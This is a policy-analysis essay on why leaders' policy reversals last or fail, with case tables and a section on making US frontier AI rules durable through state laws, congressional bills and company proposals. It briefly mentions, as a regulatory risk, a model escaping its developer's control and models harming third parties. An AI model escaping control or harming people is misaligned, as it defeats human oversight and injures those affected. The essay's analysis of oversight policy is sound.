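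The 59% figure includes partly kept promises and gives every promise equal weight, so a party could keep most of its promises and still drop the most important one. It also covers only what a party did in government after the election, so a later government may have reversed some of the policies that count as kept promises.

### Why announcements fail when laws last

Studies of how long policies last begin when a government or electorate adopts a policy. The proposed bans on flavoured vapes, menthol cigarettes and glyphosate were never adopted, so they don't contradict the evidence that policies last. Companies that oppose a proposed ban are defending the existing policy, which gives them the advantage that Baumgartner and colleagues found. They lose that advantage once the ban is adopted, because they then have to win a new decision to remove it.

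Suppose a leader's announcement must pass four steps: a detailed proposal, a final decision, a starting date and actual enforcement. If each step independently has an 80% chance of success, about 41% of announcements will get through all four (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). If the surviving policies then face a 5% yearly risk of repeal, about 27% of the original announcements will still be in force eight years later (0.41 × 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.27). Most of the losses happen before the policy takes effect. These rates are also illustrative.

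The close referendums support this explanation better than simple survival rates do. Policies that narrowly passed and those that narrowly failed began with nearly equal support, and passing still made a large difference. Survival rates alone can't rule out that enacted policies last only because they were popular enough to pass.

Deals that help a law pass can also make it easier to undo. Scheffler (2024) calls these "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs" and shows that several major provisions of the 2010 Affordable Care Act are gone, including some that never took effect. Its tax on expensive employer health plans, for instance, was not due to start until 2018, and Congress postponed it twice before repealing it in 2019. New Zealand's smoke-free law was just as vulnerable to repeal, because its opponents won power before its main measures began.

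A change of party puts a law at risk of repeal partly because individual politicians rarely change their minds. *Long-term Consequences of Election Results* applied regression discontinuity to American legislative elections. Members did not seem to adapt their votes over time, and voters did not seem to punish them for it. A single election result affected a seat's voting record for more than 10 years in the House and more than 20 in the Senate.

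Events before enactment probably explain much, but not all, of the contrast between lasting laws and failed announcements. Thomson and colleagues found that parties keep most of their specific promises, so announcements don't usually fail. Manifesto promises may succeed more often than a president's sudden announcements because the party has agreed to them in advance. The cases in the earlier sections also all involve an organised interest with a lot at stake. None of these studies tracks leaders' mid-term changes of position, so they don't provide a failure rate for such changes.

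### Applying this to new technologies

Freitas-Groff suggests that policies can last so long that changes in technology may make them useless before politicians repeal them. A rule that applies only to AI models above a fixed amount of computing could remain law for decades, and count as a success in survival studies, even as developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing.

Fast-changing technology also attracts new attention, and policies seem to persist partly because people stop paying attention to them. Each powerful new AI model gives both supporters and opponents of a rule a reason to reopen it. Freitas-Groff found that policies persisted similarly across broad topics, but had too few measures on any narrow subject to show whether technology rules are different.

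A bigger obstacle to applying these findings is that many technology policies are not statutes or referendum measures. None of these studies measures how long companies keep voluntary commitments, how long agency guidance lasts or how often governments stop enforcing a law. American policy on frontier AI has relied heavily on voluntary commitments, so the survival rates of statutes and referendum measures probably overstate how durable it is.

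## What separated the changes that lasted from those that did not

The larger studies do not track leaders' changes of position, so the best evidence comes from comparing the cases. In the table, "time to legal force" runs from the public announcement to the day the main measure took effect. "So far" means the leader who made the change is still in office, and a dash means the change has not faced that test.

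| Change of position | Direction | Instrument | Time to legal force | Main opponents | Main organised supporters | Leader's term | Next leader | In practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flavoured vape ban (Trump, 2019) | Stricter | Guidance | Never | Vape makers, vapers | Health groups | No | – | No |
| Menthol ban (Biden, 2021) | Stricter | Agency rule | Never | Tobacco companies, some civil rights groups | Health groups, NAACP | As a draft | No | No |
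| Easier vape sales (Trump, 2024) | Looser | Guidance, approvals | At least 18 months | Health groups | Vape and tobacco companies | So far | – | Just beginning |
| New Zealand's smoke-free Act (Ardern, 2022) | Stricter | Statute | Main measures never began | Tobacco companies | Health researchers | Yes | No | No |
| Repeal of that Act (Luxon, 2023) | Looser | Statute | 3 months | Health groups | Tobacco companies | So far | – | Yes |
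| British smoking ban (Sunak, 2023) | Stricter | Statute | 39 months | Tobacco companies, retailers | Health charities, doctors | As a promise | Yes | From January 2027 |
| CFC cuts (Reagan, 1987) | Stricter | Treaty | 15 months | Cabinet critics, European producers | EPA, later DuPont | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deeper CFC cuts (Thatcher, 1988) | Stricter | Treaty | 29 months | European producers | Scientists, other governments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
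| French glyphosate ban (Macron, 2017) | Stricter | Statement | Never | Farmers | Environmentalists | No | – | In part |
| Mexican glyphosate ban (López Obrador, 2020) | Stricter | Decree | Ban never began | Bayer, farmers, US officials | Environmentalists | No | – | No |
| Freer encryption exports (Clinton, 1999) | Looser | Agency rules | 4 months | Security agencies | Software companies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
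| Worldwide order to Apple (Starmer, 2025) | Stricter | Secret notice | Served in secret | Apple, US officials | Security agencies | No | – | In part |
| Crypto-friendly rules (Trump, 2024) | Looser | Orders, then a statute | 6 months, then 12 | Banks, progressive Democrats | Crypto companies | So far | – | Mostly |
| Crypto market-structure law (Trump, 2024) | Looser | Bill | Never | Banks, Democrats | Crypto companies | Stalled | – | No |
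| Australian age limit (Albanese, 2024) | Stricter | Statute | 15 months | Platforms, some child rights groups | Parents, News Corp | So far | – | In part |
| TikTok sale law (Biden, 2024) | Stricter | Statute | 10 months | TikTok | Both parties in Congress | Yes | On paper | Late, in part |
| Sparing TikTok (Trump, 2024) | Looser | Non-enforcement | 10 months | China critics in Congress | TikTok and its investors | So far | – | Yes |
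| British AI testing institute (Sunak, 2023) | Stricter | State body | None needed | None organised | Security agencies | Yes | Yes | When companies agree |
| British frontier AI law (Starmer, 2024) | Stricter | Manifesto | Never | No recorded campaign | ControlAI, some MPs and peers | No | No | No |
| AI order 14110 (Biden, 2023) | Stricter | Executive order | At once | Trump's campaign | AI safety groups | Yes | No | In part |
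| AI order 14409 (Trump, 2026) | Stricter | Executive order | 4 weeks | Sacks, Musk, Zuckerberg | OpenAI, Anthropic, Bannon's allies | So far | – | In part |

Nine of the 15 changes towards stricter rules failed or, in the case of the TikTok law, went unenforced for a year. Of the six changes towards looser rules, only the crypto market-structure bill has failed. Companies usually want looser rules, so a leader who loosens them tends to face weaker opponents. But the comparison overstates how well looser rules last, because later leaders have had a chance to undo only one of the six changes, Clinton's export rules.

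### Most failures came before anyone had to comply

Five of the ten failures never gained legal force: the vape, menthol and French glyphosate bans, the crypto bill and Labour's AI law. Two more did, but New Zealand's coalition repealed the smoke-free Act before its main measures began, and López Obrador postponed his ban days before the deadline. The other three, the order to Apple, Biden's AI order and the TikTok law, failed after their main duties had taken effect.

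Seven of the 21 changes (33%) failed before anyone had to comply. Thirteen took effect, and three of those (23%) failed later. Pressure therefore stopped more measures early than it undid later, but only measures that survived the early pressure could be undone later. With so few cases, the difference between the two rates means little.

A clearer difference is who ended each measure. Trump, Macron and Starmer each gave up his own proposal before it had legal force. Once measures were law, new leaders ended or suspended some of them (the New Zealand Act, the TikTok law and Biden's AI order), and American officials pressed for a retreat from others (in Mexico and in the Apple case). Companies alone did not persuade the leader who had made the law to take it back in any of these five cases, though they did try to recruit help. Bayer, for example, worked with American trade officials against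 Mexico's ban.

The table probably undercounts early failures, because many drafts never become public. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes the progress of one draft that did, an order for a self-regulatory body for AI developers.

### Legal form and speed

Changes of position made through weak instruments mostly did not last. Macron's statement did not lead to a full ban, Labour's manifesto line did not lead to a law, and Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day. The ozone treaty, the strongest instrument in the table, has lasted, partly because DuPont changed sides.

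Passing a law did not guarantee that a change would last. New Zealand's Parliament repealed the smoke-free Act under urgency just before midnight on 28 February 2024, according to RNZ's *Smokefree generation law scrapped by coalition government* (2024). Trump left the TikTok law in place but told the Justice Department not to enforce it. By contrast, Britain's AI institute has operated under three prime ministers without a statute.

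A policy's legal form matters because it determines how many people must agree to end the policy and whether they must do so openly. In New Zealand, a majority in one chamber was enough. Trump needed only his attorney general to suspend the TikTok law. Congress did not repeal a regulatory statute in any of the American cases, so those cases don't test how much protection the Senate's 60-vote hurdle gives.

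How quickly a change took effect only partly explains whether it lasted. The British smoking ban will have taken 39 months to start, longer than any other change in the table that became law, and it has kept the support of three prime ministers. Biden's AI order took effect immediately and lasted less than 15 months. Delayed policies were abandoned when an election came before they took effect and the winner disagreed with them, as happened in New Zealand but not in Britain.

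### Substitutes and divided industries

Affordable substitutes help explain why the CFC cuts succeeded and the glyphosate bans did not, but they explain little about tobacco. Trump's ban would have left tobacco-flavoured vapes on sale, and Biden's would have left ordinary cigarettes, so users of the banned products would still have had a similar product available, though many did not want it. Substitutes hardly matter to encryption or crypto, where the dispute was about who may see data or sell tokens.

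Splits within an industry have a mixed record. DuPont's change of side made the ozone treaty much harder to undo, and the banks' fight with crypto companies helped to stall the market-structure bill. But *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Trump cancelled the signing of his AI order in May 2026 even though Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured its voluntary testing.

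Support from OpenAI and Anthropic may have helped to save part of the plan. Some industry officials wanted to cut the government's early access from 90 days to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. Trump settled on 30 days. A split within an industry seems to protect a policy best when one side will make money from it. DuPont expected to sell the replacements for CFCs, while OpenAI and Anthropic had no comparable product that depended on the order.

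### Who would lose if the policy ended

Having organised supporters does not explain much about which changes lasted, because almost every change had them, including most of those that failed. *Creating a smokefree generation*, from Britain's professional body for children's doctors (RCPCH), describes how the RCPCH's members and staff worked to influence the tobacco bill. New Zealand's health researchers also fought for their Act but lost.

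Supporters who would lose money if a policy ended are a better sign that it will last. By 1991 DuPont had investments that depended on the CFC phase-out, and online banks and shops came to depend on strong encryption. None of the stricter policies that failed had yet given a company a comparable stake.

Researchers disagree about how common this policy feedback is. Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020) summarises political science that finds it, while *How long do policy changes matter* reports that Freitas-Groff found none in close referendums. Both findings can be right, since many ballot measures never require a company to build anything.

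Companies' investment in a policy may be a result of its survival as well as a cause, because a policy that lasts for other reasons gives them time to invest in it. The British smoking ban has held so far even though no one has invested much in it.

### Support from more than one party

In four cases, the incoming leader or party took a public position before winning power and then acted on it. Labour enacted the British smoking ban, New Zealand First got the smoke-free Act repealed, and Trump revoked Biden's AI order and suspended the TikTok law. These cases are varied enough to make the pattern convincing, although it is partly obvious, since leaders who oppose a policy will try to end it.

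The TikTok law had broad support from both parties in Congress but not from the next president, Trump, who had already come out against it. Labour's AI law is the main exception to the pattern, because Burnham's government has rejected it even though his own party promised it.

New Zealand shows that losing one election can affect a policy for a long time. Labour has promised to restore the generational ban, but after the November 2026 election it has no path to government even with the Opportunity Party's support, according to *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?* (MacManus, 2026). Labour and its allies won 58 of the 130 seats, and Opportunity's seven would bring them to only 65, half the seats. Agreement between the main parties still looks distant, since National and New Zealand First did not attend the August forum where Labour made its promise, an absence Health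 Coalition Aotearoa noted with disappointment.

This explanation does not account for why a successor holds a particular view. Lobbyists can try to influence that view before an election, as crypto companies did with donations in 2024.

### Why the leader changed, and who could reach him

Trump seems to have adopted the 2019 vape ban largely for his family. At the announcement, he said his wife, who has a teenage son, felt "very strongly" about it, according to news reports collected in KFF Health News' *Once upon a time everything seemed ready to go for Trump's e-cigarette*. An adviser told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2019) that by November other matters, including the televised impeachment hearings, were overwhelming him.

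A position may last longer when the reason for it recurs. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes how Trump's administration spent its first year dismantling Biden's AI safety measures. After Mythos, however, the administration began working with companies on early access. Votes and money can also be recurring reasons, as with Trump's support for TikTok and crypto.

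Good evidence was not enough to secure a policy. New science helped change Thatcher's position on CFCs, but Biden delayed the menthol rule even though his own agency expected it to prevent hundreds of thousands of deaths. Motives are harder to establish than votes or dates, so this explanation rests on weaker evidence than most of the others.

Access to the leader had its clearest effect in May 2026. Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks spoke to Trump on the evening before the planned signing of his AI executive order or the next morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* also names all three and reports that the industry's push appealed to sympathetic officials on the National Economic Council and the vice president's staff. Kahn writes that Sacks had reportedly indicated only days earlier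 that he would not oppose the plan.

The calls may have mattered less than they appear to. One source told Axios that the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". He signed a weaker version 12 days later. Access did not guarantee success under other leaders either. Donald Hodel, for example, lost the argument over CFCs even though he sat in Reagan's cabinet.

### Pressure from abroad

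After American threats, Mexico issued a softer decree in 2023 and Britain reportedly withdrew its worldwide order to Apple. Both governments could partly meet American demands, whereas Australia faced vaguer threats over a popular law and did not retreat. Foreign pressure can also make rules stricter, as the ozone treaty's trade restrictions did.

Britain's AI policy is harder to classify, because ministers seem to be reacting partly to what the US government might do. Despite their caution, in October 2026 they proposed a clause for the cyber security bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). If Parliament passes the clause, part of Labour's abandoned promise may return in another form. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation,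 Science and Trade Committee, 2026) still listed the lack of statutory powers to access models as a gap in British law.

### How much 21 changes can prove

The 21 changes are not independent. Six are Trump's own, and he ended or suspended three more, so an explanation that fits his habits can look like a general rule. Two pairs of changes come from opposite sides of a single dispute, one over New Zealand's smoking law and the other over TikTok. The leader has since changed in only ten of the 21 cases.

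Well-documented fights are also overrepresented among the cases. All the results were at least partly known in advance, which makes it easy to find a reason for each one, especially with nine explanations to choose from. Some classifications are debatable. For example, if the clause in the cyber security bill becomes law, Labour's promise will look less like a failure. Australia's High Court, the British tribunal hearing Apple's case and the next American president could each change a result in the table.

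With those limits, the explanations rank roughly as follows, from the most to the least convincing.

| Explanation | Confidence | Where it applies best |
|---|---|---|
| Support from the party or leader who takes over | Fairly high | Changes of government |
| Organised beneficiaries with money at stake | Moderate | Policies already in operation |
| Legal form | Moderate | Where ending a policy needs several people's consent |
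| Pressure from foreign governments | Moderate | Where a partial retreat is cheap |
| Opponents' access to the leader | Moderate for Trump, low for others | Measures he has not yet signed |
| Affordable substitutes | Moderate for chemicals, low elsewhere | Bans on a product or ingredient |
| A divided industry | Low to moderate | Where one side profits from the rule |
| Speed | Low by itself | When an election is close |
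| The leader's reason for changing | Low | During the leader's own term |

Support from the next government ranks first because only the changes that had it lasted, and this held under several legal systems. It also fits Thrower's findings on executive orders. Having beneficiaries ranks above legal form because the New Zealand and TikTok laws did not last even though they were statutes, and no companies had invested in keeping them. That ordering is based on only a few cases, and a single American statute that survived a hostile president without such companies defending it would be a good reason to reverse it.

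## What could make American frontier AI commitments outlast a president

The next American president takes office on 20 January 2029. In the earlier cases, whether a change lasted depended most on the successor's support, which nobody can guarantee. Legislators can, however, choose who enforces a rule and how many people must agree to end it. By December 2026, three states had passed frontier AI laws, but Congress had passed none of the three serious bills before it.

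### State laws that a president cannot revoke

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the first major attempt at a state law on frontier AI. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required developers to be able to shut them down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several California Democrats in Congress opposed it. Newsom objected that it applied to models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky.

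A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill from the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Large developers must publish their methods for limiting catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. They may not punish employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Since the main duties apply only to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million, a single fine is at most 0.2% of a company's yearly revenue.

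New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiations cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Illinois has since passed its own law. All three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

A president has no part in making or repealing state laws. In California and New York, an elected state attorney general enforces them, so the White House cannot suspend enforcement as Donald Trump did with the TikTok law. State politics can still undo these laws. California's SB 53 will face its first change of governor when Gavin Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

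### Attempts to override the states

The larger danger to state laws is preemption, in which a federal law overrides them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. The order could not cancel a state law by itself.

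In 2026 supporters of preempting state AI laws began to offer federal safety rules in exchange. A House draft in June, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It also barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would have let the government block unsafe models but also overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

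Supporters of preemption argue that companies should not have to follow dozens of different state laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a post for the free-market Cato Institute, calls such a patchwork costly and confusing. That could become true, but the three existing laws are similar, so the cost of following all of them is probably modest so far. Preemption would also make AI rules less durable, because if one federal law replaced the state laws and a president declined to enforce it, no rule would be left in practice.

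### Three bills in Congress

By early December none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Each bill would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer |
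| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| How officials can stop a release | By blocking a dangerous model | By refusing the approval every advanced model would need | By blocking a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

The FRONTIER Act is the loosest, with no binding federal safety standards. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would set standards and could limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy of Utah. She said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

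The SAFE AI Act's weak point is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it was signed, although the commerce secretary would almost immediately gain emergency power to halt a model. If Trump signed the bill in July 2027, those measures would start in January 2029, the month the next president takes office. If he signed it any later, they would start under his successor. Most of the measures in New Zealand's smoke-free law had likewise not started when its opponents won power.

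Passing any of these bills will be hard. Democrats will control both houses from January, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto the result. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects a potentially chilly response from the White House. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills had cleared committee in the outgoing Congress by September, but none had reached the House floor. AI legislation does have some support in both parties. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing leaders that month for a vote on their own AI bill.

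### What a hostile president could do

If any of the three bills became law, a new president who disliked it would find it easiest to weaken through appointments, because a president can dismiss the commerce secretary and choose another.

Budget cuts would hurt the SAFE AI Act most because its evaluators would work for the government. Independent organisations could keep testing under the other two bills, although officials might ignore the results.

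A president could weaken the FRONTIER Act or the SAFE AI Act by doing nothing, because a company could release its model unless officials stepped in. The MONITOR Act would require approval first, so an idle regulator would leave companies unable to release anything lawfully. To weaken it, a hostile president would have to approve models without real scrutiny or promise not to punish unapproved releases. But the power to approve models is also open to the political favouritism that the Center for American Progress fears under Trump's informal system.

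The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If injured people can bring those claims themselves, no president can drop them. The bill's penalty may therefore be the most durable, even though its testing system is the most fragile of the three.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

Campaign money could affect how long an AI law lasts, because the next president will settle on a position on AI during the 2028 campaign. AI companies and investors have funded political committees on both sides of the issue. Leading the Future, which favours one national standard over separate state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which supports candidates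 of both parties who want AI safeguards.

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis in the newsletter Transformer, found that the industry's committees did poorly in November 2026 and the pro-safety ones did well. It also found that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The results are therefore better evidence of what politicians now believe is safe to support than of what the money achieved, as with Fairshake's spending on crypto. Hashim and colleagues report that AI spending in 2028 is likely to far exceed the midterm total.

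### The companies' proposals of 30 November

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's leaders both proposed limits on the same day. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would have to assess a model when it starts developing it and before using it internally.
- **Testing and audits.** A federal agency or a licensed outside body would check the company's work. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, notes that this would include simulated attempts to steal the model's weights.
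- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts would have access to the company much like an employee's.
- **A speed limit.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*.
- **Pacing.** The government could block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

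Amodei opposes a general pause. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day waiting period, about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one he wants the law to require. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in a race where companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

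Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies accept shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to prove its safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the word that actually comes next at each of N places in a text, then

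perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and a better model scores lower. The number is precise but depends on the text being predicted, so a law would have to specify a test text and keep companies from training on it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal doesn't set out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

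### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who helped persuade Trump to delay his AI order in May, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies already in the market. Sacks argued that large AI companies can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits, while the many businesses that build small custom models cannot. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post for the conservative National Review, Terry (2026) described a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic.

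A law can answer much of the complaint about costs by leaving small companies out, as California's main duties do. The original FRONTIER Act varied its requirements with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lighter rules for small companies also leave a gap, because safety advocates warn that people can download small models and strip out their safeguards.

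The better evidence of self-interest is a draft bill that Anthropic had quietly shown to members of Congress and that Politico published in October. The bill would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Companies could have paid their own evaluators, and the bill would have overridden some state laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

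Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent. Anthropic said the draft reflected policies it had advocated openly since June. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company promised a revision after the criticism. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly be a floor and that states should be free to go further "in most areas".

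Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking rules that are too heavy for its rivals, while safety advocates accuse it of seeking rules that are too light for itself. Both could be partly right about different clauses. A rule that serves a company's interests can still be good and last, as the ozone treaty that DuPont supported showed. But DuPont had a replacement product to sell. Anthropic and OpenAI do not, so they would gain mainly from rules that hold competitors to precautions the two companies already take. Either company might lose interest in such rules if it fell behind.

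### How AI differs from the earlier cases

Frontier AI changes faster than tobacco or refrigerants did. Eighteen months is a normal delay for a new regulator, but several generations of models could appear in that time.

National security gives presidents more power over frontier AI than they had over cigarettes. They can use export controls and classified tests without new legislation, as Trump did in June 2026, so strict action can start or stop quickly.

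Rivalry with China gives any president a ready argument for loosening the rules. Even Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A law that slowed only American companies would be easier to attack than one that came with an agreement or chip export controls.

AI companies are asking for rules, much as crypto companies wanted a statute, but it is new for leading companies to ask for limits on their own main product. While these requests last, they weaken one source of counter-lobbying, though opponents such as Sacks and the investors behind Leading the Future remain.

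### Ways to make a rule last

Congress could write the main duties into the law instead of leaving them to later agency rules. Joe Biden's reporting rule for AI developers was still unfinished when he left office. A president could still decline to enforce a statutory duty, but the usual five-year limit on seeking penalties is longer than a presidential term. If a company broke the law in February 2029, a new administration could still seek penalties in 2033. That threat is weaker if the president wins a second term.

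A regulator funded by fees from developers would not need Congress to vote it money each year. That would protect it from budget cuts but not from its own leadership. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, but in February 2025 Trump's acting director declined to request the next payment.

A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Lawsuits don't depend on the president, but most are filed after the damage is done, and a catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns. Congress could also let state attorneys general enforce a federal AI law, as it did with children's online privacy in 1998. State enforcement would have made the TikTok law much harder to suspend, and it may be the cheapest protection available.

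Scheduled reviews can leave rules in force while they are reconsidered, as with the Montreal Protocol's reviews and California's yearly review of the definitions in SB 53. If a law has an expiry date, its supporters must win a new vote to keep it, and its opponents can end it by blocking that vote.

A president can probably withdraw from an international treaty unilaterally, so signing one adds little protection unless leaving carries a penalty, as it did under the ozone treaty's trade restrictions. The AI incident hotline that the United States and China agreed to in September has no comparable penalty.

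State laws combined with a federal minimum that states can also enforce would probably survive a hostile president best, because several governments would have to decide to end them. Independent funding alone would add the least.

### The case against fixing rules early

A rule that lasts can also lock in a mistake. Three states still use Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after three years developers could match a model trained at the threshold with about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations (10²⁶ ÷ 3³), far too few for the rule to apply. The rule would still impose paperwork on models above the threshold that might be harmless.

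Early rules also give some groups a reason to defend them. Auditors would lobby to keep audits, and established companies might support a licence that kept newcomers out.

People who want strict regulation also have reason to worry. Hashim warned that Anthropic's draft could prevent stronger rules later, because Congress might consider the matter settled. A weak federal law that also overrode state laws would be the worst result for supporters of strict regulation, since it would block improvements both in Congress and in the states.

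Waiting is also risky. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) argues that Congress failed when it left social media companies to regulate themselves. If the worst warnings about AI are correct, some harms would be irreversible, whereas Congress can repeal a bad law, even if slowly.

Congress could ease much of this conflict by making some parts of a law harder to change than others. The statute itself should contain the duties to report incidents and admit outside testers, which are fairly cheap and produce the evidence needed to correct the other rules. Computing thresholds, test methods and waiting periods are more likely to be wrong, so a regulator should be able to revise them without a new Act. Congress would have to grant that power explicitly, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading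 of an unclear statute. But a hostile president's appointees could use the same power to loosen the rules. A minimum standard in the statute would limit how far they could go, though Congress would have to set it based on what it knows now.
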